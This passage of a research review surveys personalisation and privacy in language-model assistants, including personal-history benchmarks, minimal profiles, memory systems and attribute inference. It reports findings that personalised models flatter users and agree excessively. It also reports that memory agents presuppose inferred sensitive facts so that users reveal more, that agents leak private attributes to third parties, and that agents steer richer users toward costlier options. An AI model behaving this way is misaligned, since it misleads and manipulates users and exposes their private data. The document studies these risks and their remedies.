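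Su and colleagues found a similar curve on LaMP-QA. Scores rose rapidly with the first few items of history and then levelled off, with small dips that they attribute to irrelevant or conflicting preferences. They also improved the answers without adding data about the user. They first used a model to generate explanations of why a response suited its user in about 66,000 past interactions. They then grouped the explanations into 13 general factors, such as whether an answer fits the user's practical constraints or existing knowledge. For each new request, their system selects the factors that matter most and adds them to the prompt alongside the user's history.

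Giving the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro a user's history raised its LaMP-QA score from 0.49 to 0.65. Adding the selected factors to the same history raised it to 0.76, so better guidance improved the score about two-thirds as much as the personal data had. The much smaller Qwen3-8B gained 0.09 from the history and only 0.03 more from the factors.

Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization*, had a model write Amazon reviews of books, films and CDs as a particular customer would. The score jumped when the model received one of the customer's past reviews and rose more slowly with each further one. But the jump overstates what a single review can do. The method compares the embedding of the customer's review, $e_{\text{own}}$, with the embeddings $e_j$ of reviews that $m$ other people wrote about the same product:

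$$e_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(e_{\text{own}} - e_j\right)$$

The result represents how this customer differs from other customers. Personalising with even one of the customer's reviews therefore also uses other people's reviews. Customers whose reviews were furthest from the average gained the most from personalisation, and they are probably also the easiest to identify from a leaked profile.

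### Vague requests and long histories

A long history might help more when a user hasn't said clearly what they want. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform that combines videos with a shop. Each shopper had searched at least twice and looked at ten or more products or videos before buying. The model saw one of the shopper's searches, some of their history from the previous 60 days and the products they had viewed (about 14 on average), and had to pick the product they bought. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

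| Correct first choice | No history | 6 records | 60 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, vague early search | 23.8% | 24.7% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.2, specific later search | 33.4% | 35.2% | 37.4% |
| UniSAR, vague early search | 14.1% | not tested | 25.9% |
| UniSAR, specific later search | 18.3% | not tested | 29.2% |

A vague search might be "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), and a specific one "oversized long-sleeve". GPT-5.2 did better on specific searches with no history than on vague ones with 60 records from two months of observation. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of specific searches, because shoppers typed them after browsing, when some may already have found the product they went on to buy.

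UniSAR is a recommender system trained on shoppers' past searches and orders, rather than a language model. On vague searches, this history raised its score by 84%, compared with 7.6% for GPT-5.2. The records therefore contained useful information that the language models mostly failed to use. The flattening in the other studies may also partly reflect the limits of their models. A model that used long histories better could benefit from even the fiftieth record, which would give a company more reason to collect it.

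### PRISM-X

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge models personalised for them. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries had described themselves and how they wanted an AI to behave, and rated replies from 21 language models. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned for the paid experiment.

Each participant chatted with four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers made the second by training that model further on everyone's 2023 ratings. For the third, they used the same ratings but also learned a separate setting for each person:

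$$e_i = V w_i$$

Here $V$ is a set of patterns that all users share, and $w_i$ is the mixture of them that best fits person $i$'s ratings. The resulting $e_i$ takes up the space of only ten tokens at the start of each prompt.

The fourth model received facts about the participant in its prompt instead of learning from the ratings in this way. For some participants, these were only demographic details such as age, gender and employment. For others, the prompt also included a profile that GPT-4o had written from their stated preferences, old conversations and ratings. Half of the participants got a larger, 70-billion-parameter version of this model.

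The participants held four conversations, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. Each time, they picked the best of four opening replies, chatted for at least two minutes, rated each model out of 100 and stated the most they would hypothetically pay for it per week.

| Model | First choice after one reply | Rating compared with generic | Weekly price compared with generic |
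|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 | +$0.33 |
| Trained with a setting for each person | 31.8% | +5.78 | +$0.43 |
| Personal facts in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 | −$0.22 |

Three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on the pooled opinions of the whole group. The individual setting added less than 1.5 points out of 100, and it made no significant difference to which model people ranked first after a full conversation. Everyone who tried the pooled model had contributed ratings to it, but a newcomer could use it without providing any.

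Putting personal facts in the prompt did not make the model more popular than the generic one. The individually trained model averaged 65 out of 100, which puts the generic model at about 59. The model given a written profile, drawn from the person's old conversations and ratings, also averaged 59, and the model given only demographics averaged 52.

Kirk and colleagues used small models, did not optimise the prompts and expect better results from leading models, so these results do not show that prompting fails in commercial chatbots. Reply length also explains much of the prompted model's disadvantage. Its first replies averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 355 for the trained models, and people tended to choose longer replies. When the researchers adjusted for length, the disadvantage was no longer significant in choices or rankings, while the individually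 trained model kept a significant lead over the generic one.

The trained models also flattered participants more and acted more like friends, and participants rated them higher for both. Some of the improvement in personalisation ratings may therefore reflect flattery. The experiment was too short to show whether people would still want the flattery after a month.

Participants preferred methods that use what people deliberately provide, such as ratings or stated preferences, giving them an average acceptability score of 74.2 out of 100. Methods that infer preferences from chat history, demographics, psychological traits or bodily signals scored 52.5. When shown the statement they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still described what they wanted, so a service may not need to keep monitoring people to stay up to date.

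### Real users and simulated ones

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o received the person's demographics, description of their values and statement about how an AI should behave. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real participants. When it judged transcripts of the participants' conversations, it reversed the top two, which had been close.

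GPT-4o did much worse at predicting individuals. It picked the participant's favourite model 40.1% of the time from the real transcripts and 32.3% from its own conversations, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. A fairly rich profile of a person therefore did little to help GPT-4o predict which replies that person would like.

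The simulated users also behaved differently from real ones. Real people raised abortion, immigration and the war between Israel and the Palestinians, while simulated users tended towards remote work and universal basic income. In their own conversations, simulated users ranked the model in the first position best 44.9% of the time and the model in the last position best 7.2% of the time. Real users showed only a slight preference for the last position. When real users flattered a model, it tended to flatter them more in its next reply, but when simulated users did so, it tended to flatter them less.

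The most important difference for privacy research is that simulated users disclose more about themselves than real users do. Simulated users averaged 3.93 on a ten-point scale of how much they volunteered about their lives and beliefs, while real users averaged 2.54. A developer who tests a personal agent on simulated users will probably overestimate how much real users will tell it.

### Choosing the smallest useful profile

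If a few records are enough, a system needs a way to find them and then stop. Liu and colleagues built one, called ENOUGH, which chooses records separately for each request:

1. A search program retrieves up to 20 records that are relevant to the request.
2. Starting with an empty profile, a small model called the controller gives a score to each record and to the option of stopping.
3. If no record scores higher than stopping, the profile is finished. Otherwise the controller adds the best record and scores the remaining ones again, up to a limit of ten.
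4. The main model reads the request and the finished profile and writes one answer.

The score of a profile $S$ combines three quantities:

$$J(S) = g(S) + 0.4\,p(S) - 0.1\,c(S)$$

Here $g$ is how much the profile helps compared with no profile, $p$ is how much more it helps than similar records from other people, and $c$ is the profile's length. Suppose one record gives $g = 0.50$, $p = 0.25$ and $c = 0.4$. The score is 0.50 + 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.56. A second record raises $g$ to 0.52, but $p$ falls to 0.22 and $c$ doubles to 0.8, so the score drops to about 0.53. The controller should stop at one record unless a later one would make up the difference.

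The true values of $g$ and $p$ depend on what the user would really have written, so they are unknown at the time of a request. The controller learned from past cases to predict them. For each case, the researchers tried many possible profiles and measured how probable each one made the user's real text. They also swapped in matching records from three other people. So although the system uses little of each person's data in its prompts, training it took a large collection of many people's data.

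The finished profiles averaged 510 tokens, compared with 931 for supplying the five most relevant records. Accuracy also rose, from 64.5% to 68.6% in identifying which paper an author had cited and from 49.8% to 53.9% in tagging films. Removing length from the score made profiles 45% longer but raised the quality index only from 99.9 to 100.2.

In an audit, the controller stopped adding records too early in 8.8% of cases and too late in 10.7%. Forcing it to add one more record after it had chosen to stop improved the overall score in 18.0% of cases and made the answer worse in 16.9%. Forcing it to add three improved the score in 9.9% of cases and made the answer worse in 35.9%.

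This method reduces what the main model reads but not what the company stores. ENOUGH still needs a full history to search, and a different request may call for different records. If the history and the controller were on the user's phone, though, the phone could send the company only the few records each request needed.

### What extra context costs

Unneeded personal data can also make answers worse in ways that benchmarks of writing style don't measure. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with and without a profile of ten user attributes, including age, income level, physical and mental health, mood and preferences. They looked for irrelevant references to the user, narrower advice and excessive agreement. Each pair of figures in the table gives the score without a profile, then the score with one.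 Higher scores are better.

| Model | Avoids irrelevant references | Useful options mentioned | Resists excessive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 → 86.3 | 87.4 → 34.2 | 76.2 → 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 → 26.5 | 86.2 → 40.1 | 49.0 → 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4 → 10.7 | 71.3 → 37.0 | 55.1 → 0.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100 → 60.0 | 77.8 → 50.4 | 100 → 46.5 |

The irrelevant references appeared in answers to questions whose correct answer is the same for everyone, such as arithmetic problems. Some models worked the user's mood or job into the explanation. Accuracy fell by up to 4.3 percentage points in three models checked on standard tests.

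Advice became narrower even though the researchers counted only options that would have been useful to that user. The missing options varied with the user's gender, age and physical health, sometimes along stereotyped lines. Someone with a health condition might never hear about an option that would have suited them, and couldn't tell that it was missing.

The researchers measured agreement using stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, along with invented questions on which the user had a stated preference. When they reversed the preference in the profile, 94.8% of the answers also reversed.

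Past conversations harmed responses less than the profile did. With conversations alone, GPT-5.4 made no irrelevant references and mentioned 66.4% of the useful options. This may be partly because the system always included the profile but first checked whether a question called for looking up old conversations. Asking a model to consider whether it needs the personal information before it answers also helps, but unevenly. With both a profile and past conversations, this step raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant references from 15.6 to 91.0. For GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the share of useful options mentioned from 39.1% to only 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when the model had no personal information.

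Wang and colleagues designed this as a stress test. They chose questions that a model could answer without personal information and wrote past conversations that were related to the questions but didn't help answer them. In ordinary use, some of this data would be useful, as Maria's dialysis schedule was for her holiday. The test shows the risk of attaching a full profile to every request, which is a good reason to supply personal facts only when they are needed.

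### Keeping exact values out of searchable memory

An agent can need a fact for one task without needing access to it for every other task. Wang, Si and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to a memory system called SP-Mem in *What to Remember, What to Reveal*. When a user mentions something private, the system stores a vaguer version in the memory it normally searches. It may replace a name with an alias, mask part of a number, turn an income into a range or describe an illness in general terms. It keeps the exact value in a separate store, linked to the vaguer version by a key.

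For each request, SP-Mem first works out which facts the task needs. If a preference or a vague version will do, it doesn't open the private store. If the task needs an exact value, it asks the user for permission and retrieves only that value. Maria's searchable memory might record that she has medical appointments on three mornings a week. That would be enough to keep those mornings free in Lisbon, but the agent would have to ask before using her diagnosis to find a clinic.

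In tests on 5,400 requests from 100 invented users, SP-Mem detected 99.2% of the private values it should have protected. On requests that needed only preferences, exact private values appeared in 0.33% of its answers, compared with 16% when the model received the user's whole history. When users refused permission, private values still appeared in a little over 1% of answers. The system never asked for permission unnecessarily, but it failed to ask in 8% to 16% of the cases where it should have, depending on the model.

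Exposing less personal data did not generally make personalisation worse. On tasks where the system was allowed to use whatever it needed, another model judged SP-Mem's answers to be at least as well personalised as answers based on the full history in 72% to 86% of comparisons. Task completion results were more mixed. With GPT-5.2, SP-Mem did at least as well in 65% of comparisons, but with Qwen3-14B it did worse in 55%. SP-Mem used about 30% as many tokens as the full history.

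These figures count only exact values, so they leave out what someone could infer from the vaguer versions, such as dialysis from medical appointments on the same three mornings every week. SP-Mem also offers little protection from the company that runs it, because the company's software reads the original message to detect the private parts and the company holds both stores. It benefits people who might otherwise see a stray detail in an answer, and users whose agents would otherwise pass such details on to other services.

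### Running the model on the user's device

A service can avoid receiving the user's data if the model runs on the user's phone or laptop. The user downloads the model once, and their notes, emails and conversation can stay on the device. The company that made the model doesn't see the requests unless the app sends them back, for example in error reports or cloud backups.

Other people can still see some of the data. Anyone who unlocks the phone can read the agent's memory, and so can malicious software with enough access. Search engines and booking services also receive whatever the agent sends them. Even if Maria's travel planner ran on her laptop, she would have to tell a clinic in Lisbon that she needs dialysis in order to book a session.

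The main drawback is that phones and laptops can run only fairly small models. For the tasks in LaMP, this may not matter much. When Liu and colleagues moved from a 4-billion-parameter model to one with 27 billion, accuracy on the classification tasks rose by only 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points with the existing methods they tested. A large model has a bigger advantage when an agent must carry out a long series of steps, such as comparing flights, reading the conditions and handling a cancellation. A device could do the personal part of such a job itself and send a larger model only a general question, such as which airlines refund tickets for medical reasons.

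### Sealed server processing

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for the models on its devices. According to Apple's published design, the user's device sends data only after checking cryptographic evidence that the server is running software Apple has published for outside researchers to check. The device encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. Apple also removed the tools engineers would normally use to log in and inspect a running server.

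The software on the server processes the request in readable form. Apple's staff should be unable to see it, but the user has to trust the hardware, the code and the researchers who look for flaws in both. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address from Apple, and that company can see the address but not the request. Apple can see the limited information it needs to direct the encrypted request to a suitable server.

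If a server deletes everything after each request, an agent with memory has to keep its notes somewhere else, such as on the phone, and send the relevant ones again each time. Choosing a small profile is still worthwhile, because a flaw in the server would expose only the records the phone had sent. Sealed processing, like running the model on the device, does not protect the information the agent later sends to a shop, an airline or a clinic.

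### Why differential privacy suits a personal agent poorly

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the result of a calculation will be almost the same whether or not it includes any one person's data. A randomised procedure $M$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data, and any set of results $R$,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R]$$

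A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 10,000 users have asked about kidney disease. Each person can change the count by at most one, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the company can meet the guarantee by adding random noise that shifts the count up or down by about two on average. It might publish 212 when the true count is 209. That is accurate enough for planning, but a reader could learn almost nothing from it about whether any one user had asked.

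Maria's own agent works from a dataset of one person. To satisfy the same guarantee, it would have to give her nearly the same answers as it would give anyone else in her place, but it is useful to her because its answers depend on her need for dialysis. Suppose it mentions a dialysis clinic in 1% of the holiday plans it makes for people who don't need one. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it could mention a clinic in at most 1.65% of Maria's plans. To mention one in 90% of them, it would need an $\varepsilon$ of at least 4.5, because $e^{4.5}$ is about 90. Seeing a clinic in one of her plans could then raise someone's odds that she was on dialysis by a factor of up to 90.

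Adding noise to Maria's notes before they leave her phone has the same problem, because noise that hid her dialysis would also hide which mornings she needed free. A weaker guarantee hides any single message instead of all her messages together, but her schedule might appear in only one message, in which case it would still be hidden.

Differential privacy is better suited to training on many people's data. A company could use it when training a model on pooled ratings, as in PRISM-X, to limit what the model could reveal about any one rater. The model could still learn what most raters liked, which accounted for three-quarters of the improvement in that experiment.

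## What models can work out from conversations and stored memories

A system such as SP-Mem can mask a diagnosis or a salary when the user types it, but a model can often work out such facts from messages that never state them. Researchers call this attribute inference. Someone with access to the record could therefore learn much more about a user than she remembers telling the chatbot.

### Several facts from one message

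Suppose someone types this invented request:

> Can you write a text to my sister saying I can't do dinner on Friday? I'm on nights on the ward until Saturday, and today I got stuck waiting for a hook turn and was late picking my son up from prep.

The writer says she has a sister and a son. She doesn't mention her city, job, age or income, but a model can reasonably guess all four.

| Words in the message | What they suggest | Why the guess could be wrong |
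|---|---|---|
| "hook turn" | She lives in Melbourne, where drivers at many central junctions turn right from the left-hand lane | Some other places have hook turns |
| "prep" | Her son is about five, the age at which children start school in Melbourne, so she is probably between 25 and 45 | Some schools elsewhere use the word for older children |
| "nights on the ward" | She is a nurse or a doctor, which also suggests a range of incomes | She could be a porter or a cleaner |

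In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a complaint about a hook turn on a commute, and it correctly identified the writer's city as Melbourne.

A cue is strong evidence when people with a trait are much more likely to produce it than people without. Suppose 1 in 100 of a chatbot's users lives in Melbourne, so the odds are 1 to 99, and Melburnians are 500 times as likely as other users to mention a hook turn. After the message, the odds are

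$$\frac{1}{99} \times 500 \approx 5$$

or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83%. If Melburnians are also 20 times as likely to say "prep", multiplying again gives odds of about 100 to 1. This overstates the case, because anyone else who mentions hook turns is probably Australian too and may well say "prep".

### From Reddit comments to profiles

Staab and colleagues ran the first large test of how well language models can infer personal attributes from text. They read 520 public Reddit profiles, with comments written between 2012 and early 2016, and labelled age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, relationship status and income wherever they could. They then tested nine models on the same comments. GPT-4 did best, with a first guess that matched the human label 85.5% of the time. It matched 98% of the labels for sex and 86% for location, but only 63% for income.

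The researchers did not check the answers with the Reddit users, so these figures measure how often GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers. They also picked forums where people were likely to mention personal details. The saving in labour may matter more than the exact accuracy. The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took less than a hundredth of the time, so profiling thousands of ordinary people became affordable.

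Removing obvious details from text protected privacy less than one might expect. When Staab and colleagues used a commercial tool to strip out places, names, dates, ages and sums of money, GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across the attributes they tested, the tool reduced accuracy by 41 percentage points on the easiest labels but by only 8 on the hardest, where the clue was often a turn of phrase.

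Later systems looked for far more than eight attributes. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) describes one that used GPT-4 to infer an average of 86 attributes from each Reddit user's posts, with 85% to 100% accuracy depending on the category.

Personality seems to be harder to infer. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, gave three models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, 555 interviews in which people talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The models had limited success in predicting the speakers' answers to a ten-question personality test. Specific words can reveal someone's city or job, but talkative and reserved people can describe the same bad week in much the same terms. The chatbot that told users a story about a party did better on extraversion, probably because it asked questions related to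 that trait.

### One conversation about mental health

People in distress may tell a chatbot things they would never post on a forum. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a person's profile a model could recover from a single such conversation. They took 240 profiles from a US national health survey, with equal numbers of people in low, moderate and serious distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played each person, with instructions to speak casually, treat personal information as private and deflect anything that felt too sensitive. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that had not seen the profile.

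GPT-5.4 then read each finished transcript and made up to three ranked guesses at each of 21 attributes, such as occupation, marital status and history of counselling. On average, it found enough evidence to guess at nine of them. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of those nine, or about seven attributes, which is 33% of all 21. At least one of its guesses was right for 41% of the 21.

By the more generous count, which accepts any correct guess, 239 of the 240 conversations exposed at least one of six sensitive mental-health attributes, and 108 exposed all six. This overstates the model's accuracy because some attributes have few possible values. The person's level of distress has only three, so three different guesses must include the right one, and two other attributes are yes-or-no questions about counselling. On first guesses alone, the model was right about mental-health conditions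 in 95% of the cases where it guessed, about the level of distress in 65%, and about how often the person felt depressed in 51%.

The model's guesses about the rest of a person's life are more worrying than its guesses about mental health, which a conversation about feeling low would be expected to reveal. In the worst case, the model recovered 15 of the 21 attributes, which described a married 43-year-old mother with a master's degree who treated patients in a hospital and had anxiety and depression. A colleague could probably recognise her. Longer conversations gave the model only slightly more to guess at, and the average exposure was almost the same at all three levels of distress.

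### What simulated users can show

To score a model's guesses about a speaker, researchers need to know the right answers. Real transcripts rarely include a reliable list of facts about the speaker, and compiling one would create a new privacy risk. With simulated users, researchers know every fact in advance and can also test the same user on two versions of a service.

The drawback is that what the simulated person reveals depends on the model generating the conversation. Wang and colleagues compared their simulated conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The inference model produced guesses for an average of 9.03 attributes in the simulated conversations and 9.11 in the real ones, but the attributes differed. It produced a guess about the severity of depression in 86% of simulated conversations and 27% of real ones, and about the patient's sex in 25% and 86% respectively.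 Real patients gave away more about who they were, often through passing references to their families, while simulated patients talked mostly about symptoms.

The 33% figure is therefore a rough guide, probably too high for mental health and too low for facts such as age and sex. The real sessions were also with human counsellors, so they don't show what people tell a chatbot. Comparisons between two conditions are more reliable than absolute levels, because a simulated user who talks too freely will probably do so in both.

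### Comparing agents with and without memory

Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026), in *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, used such a comparison to test whether an agent that consults its memory changes what users later say. They built 300 simulated users from the 2024 American Community Survey, giving each one a real respondent's answers on 24 attributes, including age, income, occupation, race, disability, citizenship and health insurance. Claude Sonnet 5 simulated the users, who brought a new request to a support agent in each of 80 sessions. The researchers ran the whole experiment with each of four models as the agent.

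In both conditions, the requests were identical, and the agent's model wrote a short summary after every session and added it to the record. In one condition, the agent read all the earlier summaries before replying, while in the other it had no access to them. Every fifth session, the model read the entire record and inferred all 24 attributes. Since it read the full record in both conditions, any difference in its inferences had to come from how the conversations had gone.

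The researchers measure "empirical leakage", the share of a user's attributes that the model guesses correctly from the record, averaged over all users, with less weight on attributes that overlap. For example, if the only attributes were personal income, household income and health insurance, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, a model that got both incomes right and the insurance wrong would score 0.3 + 0.3, or 60%. An answer of "undetermined" counts as wrong. The measure shows what someone could learn if they got hold of the record, for example after a leak.

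| Model | Leakage without memory | Leakage with memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 55% | 60% |

Most of the leakage did not depend on the agent's memory. Even when the agent did not consult its memory, the model correctly guessed at least half of the profile from the record, although always picking the most common answer would also get a fair number of attributes right. Memory raised that share by five to eight percentage points by the end of the 80 sessions.

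The gap between sessions with and without memory took time to appear. Users wrote less in sessions with memory, presumably because they had less to explain, so the record grew more slowly and sometimes revealed less at first. The gap then generally widened. Eighty sessions are not many for someone who uses an assistant every day. Stronger models recovered more from the same records. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66.3% with memory and 58.5% without.

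### How an agent's guess becomes a stored fact

Kaneko and colleagues traced the extra leakage to a loop that can arise with any helpful assistant. For Maria, it might run like this:

1. Maria says in one conversation that she is busy on Monday, Wednesday and Friday mornings, and in another she asks for recipes low in potassium. The summaries record both cues.
2. A month later, she asks for a packing list for a weekend away. The agent reads the summaries, takes her to be on dialysis and puts "your dialysis clinic's phone number" on the list.
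3. Maria replies that the number is already in her phone, which confirms the guess. Or she ignores that line and asks about shoes.
4. The new summary records that she attends a dialysis clinic. Later replies treat this as known, and she may add further details in response.

The packing list includes an item that makes sense only if Maria is on dialysis, without stating that she is. Users can easily leave such an assumption unchallenged, which can have the same effect as agreeing with it. The models were told to summarise only what the user had said, but their summaries sometimes included a value that only the agent had introduced and the user had not contradicted.

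The timing of the disclosures shows that the agent's replies caused the difference. The table gives the share of users' messages that revealed the exact value of at least one attribute.

| Messages | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| First session, when the memory is empty | 14.3% | 13.9% |
| Opening message of a later session | 21.2% | 20.5% |
| Later messages in those sessions | 18.5% | 12.1% |

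As expected, the conditions with and without memory looked alike in the first session, when the agent had nothing to remember, and in the opening message of each session, which users wrote before seeing a reply. They differed only after the agent had replied. With memory, 38% of the agent's replies brought up a value from an earlier session.

The replies mainly turned hints into exact values. For attributes that users had already hinted at, they gave an exact value for the first time 1.5 times per 100 messages with memory and 0.7 times without. For attributes they had never hinted at, the rates were almost equal, at 0.6 and 0.5.

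The researchers also tested whether the agent's mentions of an attribute and the user's disclosures reinforce each other. From session 41 to session 50, they had another model delete every mention of certain randomly chosen attributes from the agent's replies. Out of every 1,000 attributes, users revealed the exact value of 58 for the first time when the mentions were kept and 37 when they were deleted, a difference of 21. If each mention had affected only the user's next message, the difference would have been about 9. A mention therefore also makes later mentions more likely, and those lead users to reveal more.

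### Why correcting or refusing can also reveal facts

A user can correct an agent's wrong guess, but a correction such as "No, I rent" reveals the true answer, and saying nothing leaves the error in the record. In a study by Kaneko and colleagues, simulated users in ordinary conversations corrected 31% of the wrong values that the agent brought up from earlier sessions, and 33% of the wrong values reappeared in the model's next set of guesses. When the researchers made the users avoid stating their attributes, corrections fell to 3% and 52% of the wrong values reappeared.

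Refusing to discuss a subject can be revealing too, because people are more likely to refuse when the answer is sensitive. Among users who had to avoid stating their attributes, those without health insurance declined to discuss it 21% of the time when the agent mentioned it, compared with 7% for those who had it. After a refusal, the model was more likely to guess that the user was uninsured. Its accuracy rose from 27% to 41% for uninsured users and fell from 90% to 71% for insured users.

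A refusal is in fact fairly weak evidence. If 10% of users have no insurance, the share of uninsured people among those who refuse is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.21}{0.10 \times 0.21 + 0.90 \times 0.07} = 0.25$$

A model that took every refusal to answer as a sign that the user had no insurance would be wrong three times out of four. It could record an insured user as uninsured because she found the question intrusive. However, these refusal rates are based on Claude's idea of what people find sensitive, and real users may refuse different questions.

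### A pilot with eight people

Kaneko and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which eight people brought their own requests to an agent over 30 sessions. The agent's memory switched on or off every five sessions, and the participants didn't know when. The researchers told them not to state any of eight attributes, including age, occupation and income.

By the end, the model had correctly guessed three to six of the eight attributes for each person. Across the group, 31 of the first correct guesses of an attribute came in sessions with memory and 7 in sessions without. All eight people showed this pattern, including the four who had started without memory. For seven of them, the model correctly guessed at least one attribute that they did not recall stating.

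The agent mentioned the participants' attributes about four times as often when its memory was on. In those sessions, the participants let 80% of the mentions pass and affirmed 11%, despite their instructions. Eight participants are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the loop is evidently not just an artifact of how Claude plays a user.

### What breaks the loop

The most successful remedy was a paragraph added to the agent's instructions. It allowed the agent to use what the user had asked for, tried or preferred in the past, but barred it from stating a personal attribute, presupposing it or asking the user to confirm it unless the user raised it in the current conversation.

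Kaneko and colleagues compared this with four ways of cleaning the text. One filter made the simulated user rewrite any message that stated an attribute, and a stricter filter also rejected messages that hinted at one. The other two methods used an anonymising program to rewrite either the user's messages or the stored summaries. The table averages the results for Qwen and DeepSeek. Claude rated the replies from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and for coherence with what the user had said in earlier sessions.

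| Condition | Leakage | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53% | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Memory | 58% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Memory, agent instructed not to mention attributes | 53% | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Memory, filter on statements | 53% | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| Memory, filter on statements and hints | 47% | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Memory, anonymised messages | 49% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Memory, anonymised summaries | 51% | 4.0 | 3.5 |

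The instruction removed the extra leakage that memory had caused but slightly reduced coherence. The filter on statements reduced leakage to the same level but lost nearly half of the quality gain from memory. The stricter filter made the agent no better than one without memory. No real service could use that filter, because it checks each message against the user's true profile.

Even with the instruction, the model could still guess 53% of the profile from the record, so the record was not safe. A service mainly concerned about leaks could do better by anonymising messages or summaries, if its users would accept an agent that remembers less. With the instruction, Maria's agent could still keep her three mornings free because she had asked for that before, but it probably wouldn't mention a clinic in Lisbon until she did.

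Memory also had less effect on leakage when agents read fewer of the stored summaries. In further tests with a different model playing the users, some agents looked up only the five most relevant summaries for each message instead of reading them all. The difference in leakage between agents with and without memory fell from 11 points to 6 with Qwen and from 8 to 3 with DeepSeek.

### What an agent's messages tell other people

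A personal agent can also reveal private information about its user to people who never see the stored record. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel for someone with diabetes and asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The message doesn't mention diabetes, but the colleague arranging the trip can easily guess it.

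The researchers tested five recent models on routine tasks such as booking lodgings and ordering meals. Each invented user had memories that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as a pregnancy, a religion or money trouble, and the scores covered only tasks that did not require the agent to act on that attribute. Another model read the agent's reply and had up to three guesses at the attribute. The researchers measured how often it named the attribute, then subtracted how often it did so when the agent had no such memories. They also tried instructing the agent to share only the personal details that the recipient needed.

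| Model | Guessable, ordinary instructions | Guessable, privacy instruction | Stated outright, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40.8% | 25.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.1% | 16.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.4% | 16.3% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55.7% | 27.4% | 2.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 61.3% | 37.4% | 14.7% |

With the privacy instruction, most of the models almost never named the attribute, but their replies still revealed it fairly often through requests for pasteurised food, a room away from the lifts or a meal without added salt. Each case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, so the risk from a single message is lower. The recipient was a model instructed to look for private attributes, so it would notice more than a busy hotel clerk.

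Removing the name of a condition from memory made little difference to how often it was guessed. With the privacy instruction, the first guess about GPT-6.1 Sol's user was right in 21.0% of cases when the agent had the original records and 20.6% when Huang and colleagues had removed the name but left the other details. A record of insulin purchases, for example, is enough to suggest diabetes. Careful wording can still help, because an agent can ask whether the room has a refrigerator without saying why the user needs one.

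### More expensive options for richer users

Agents can also use what they infer to steer their own users. The $601 flight to Chicago came from one of the 325,000 trials that Priyanshu and colleagues ran on 13 models. Their 32 invented users covered every combination of high or low wealth, senior or junior employment, good or poor health, stable or disrupted lives, and rich or poor neighbourhoods. All 32 made the same requests, and the agents chose from a fixed list of 200 flights, 200 health insurance plans or 200 doctoral programmes. The table shows how much more, on average, the options recommended to richer users cost than those recommended to poorer users.

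| Model | Flights | Health insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

Most of the price difference between richer and poorer users came from agents recommending more expensive options to richer users. When agents had personal information, the flights they recommended cost $85 more for richer users and $51 less for poorer users than when they had none. The insurance they recommended cost $172 more for richer users and $14 less for poorer users.

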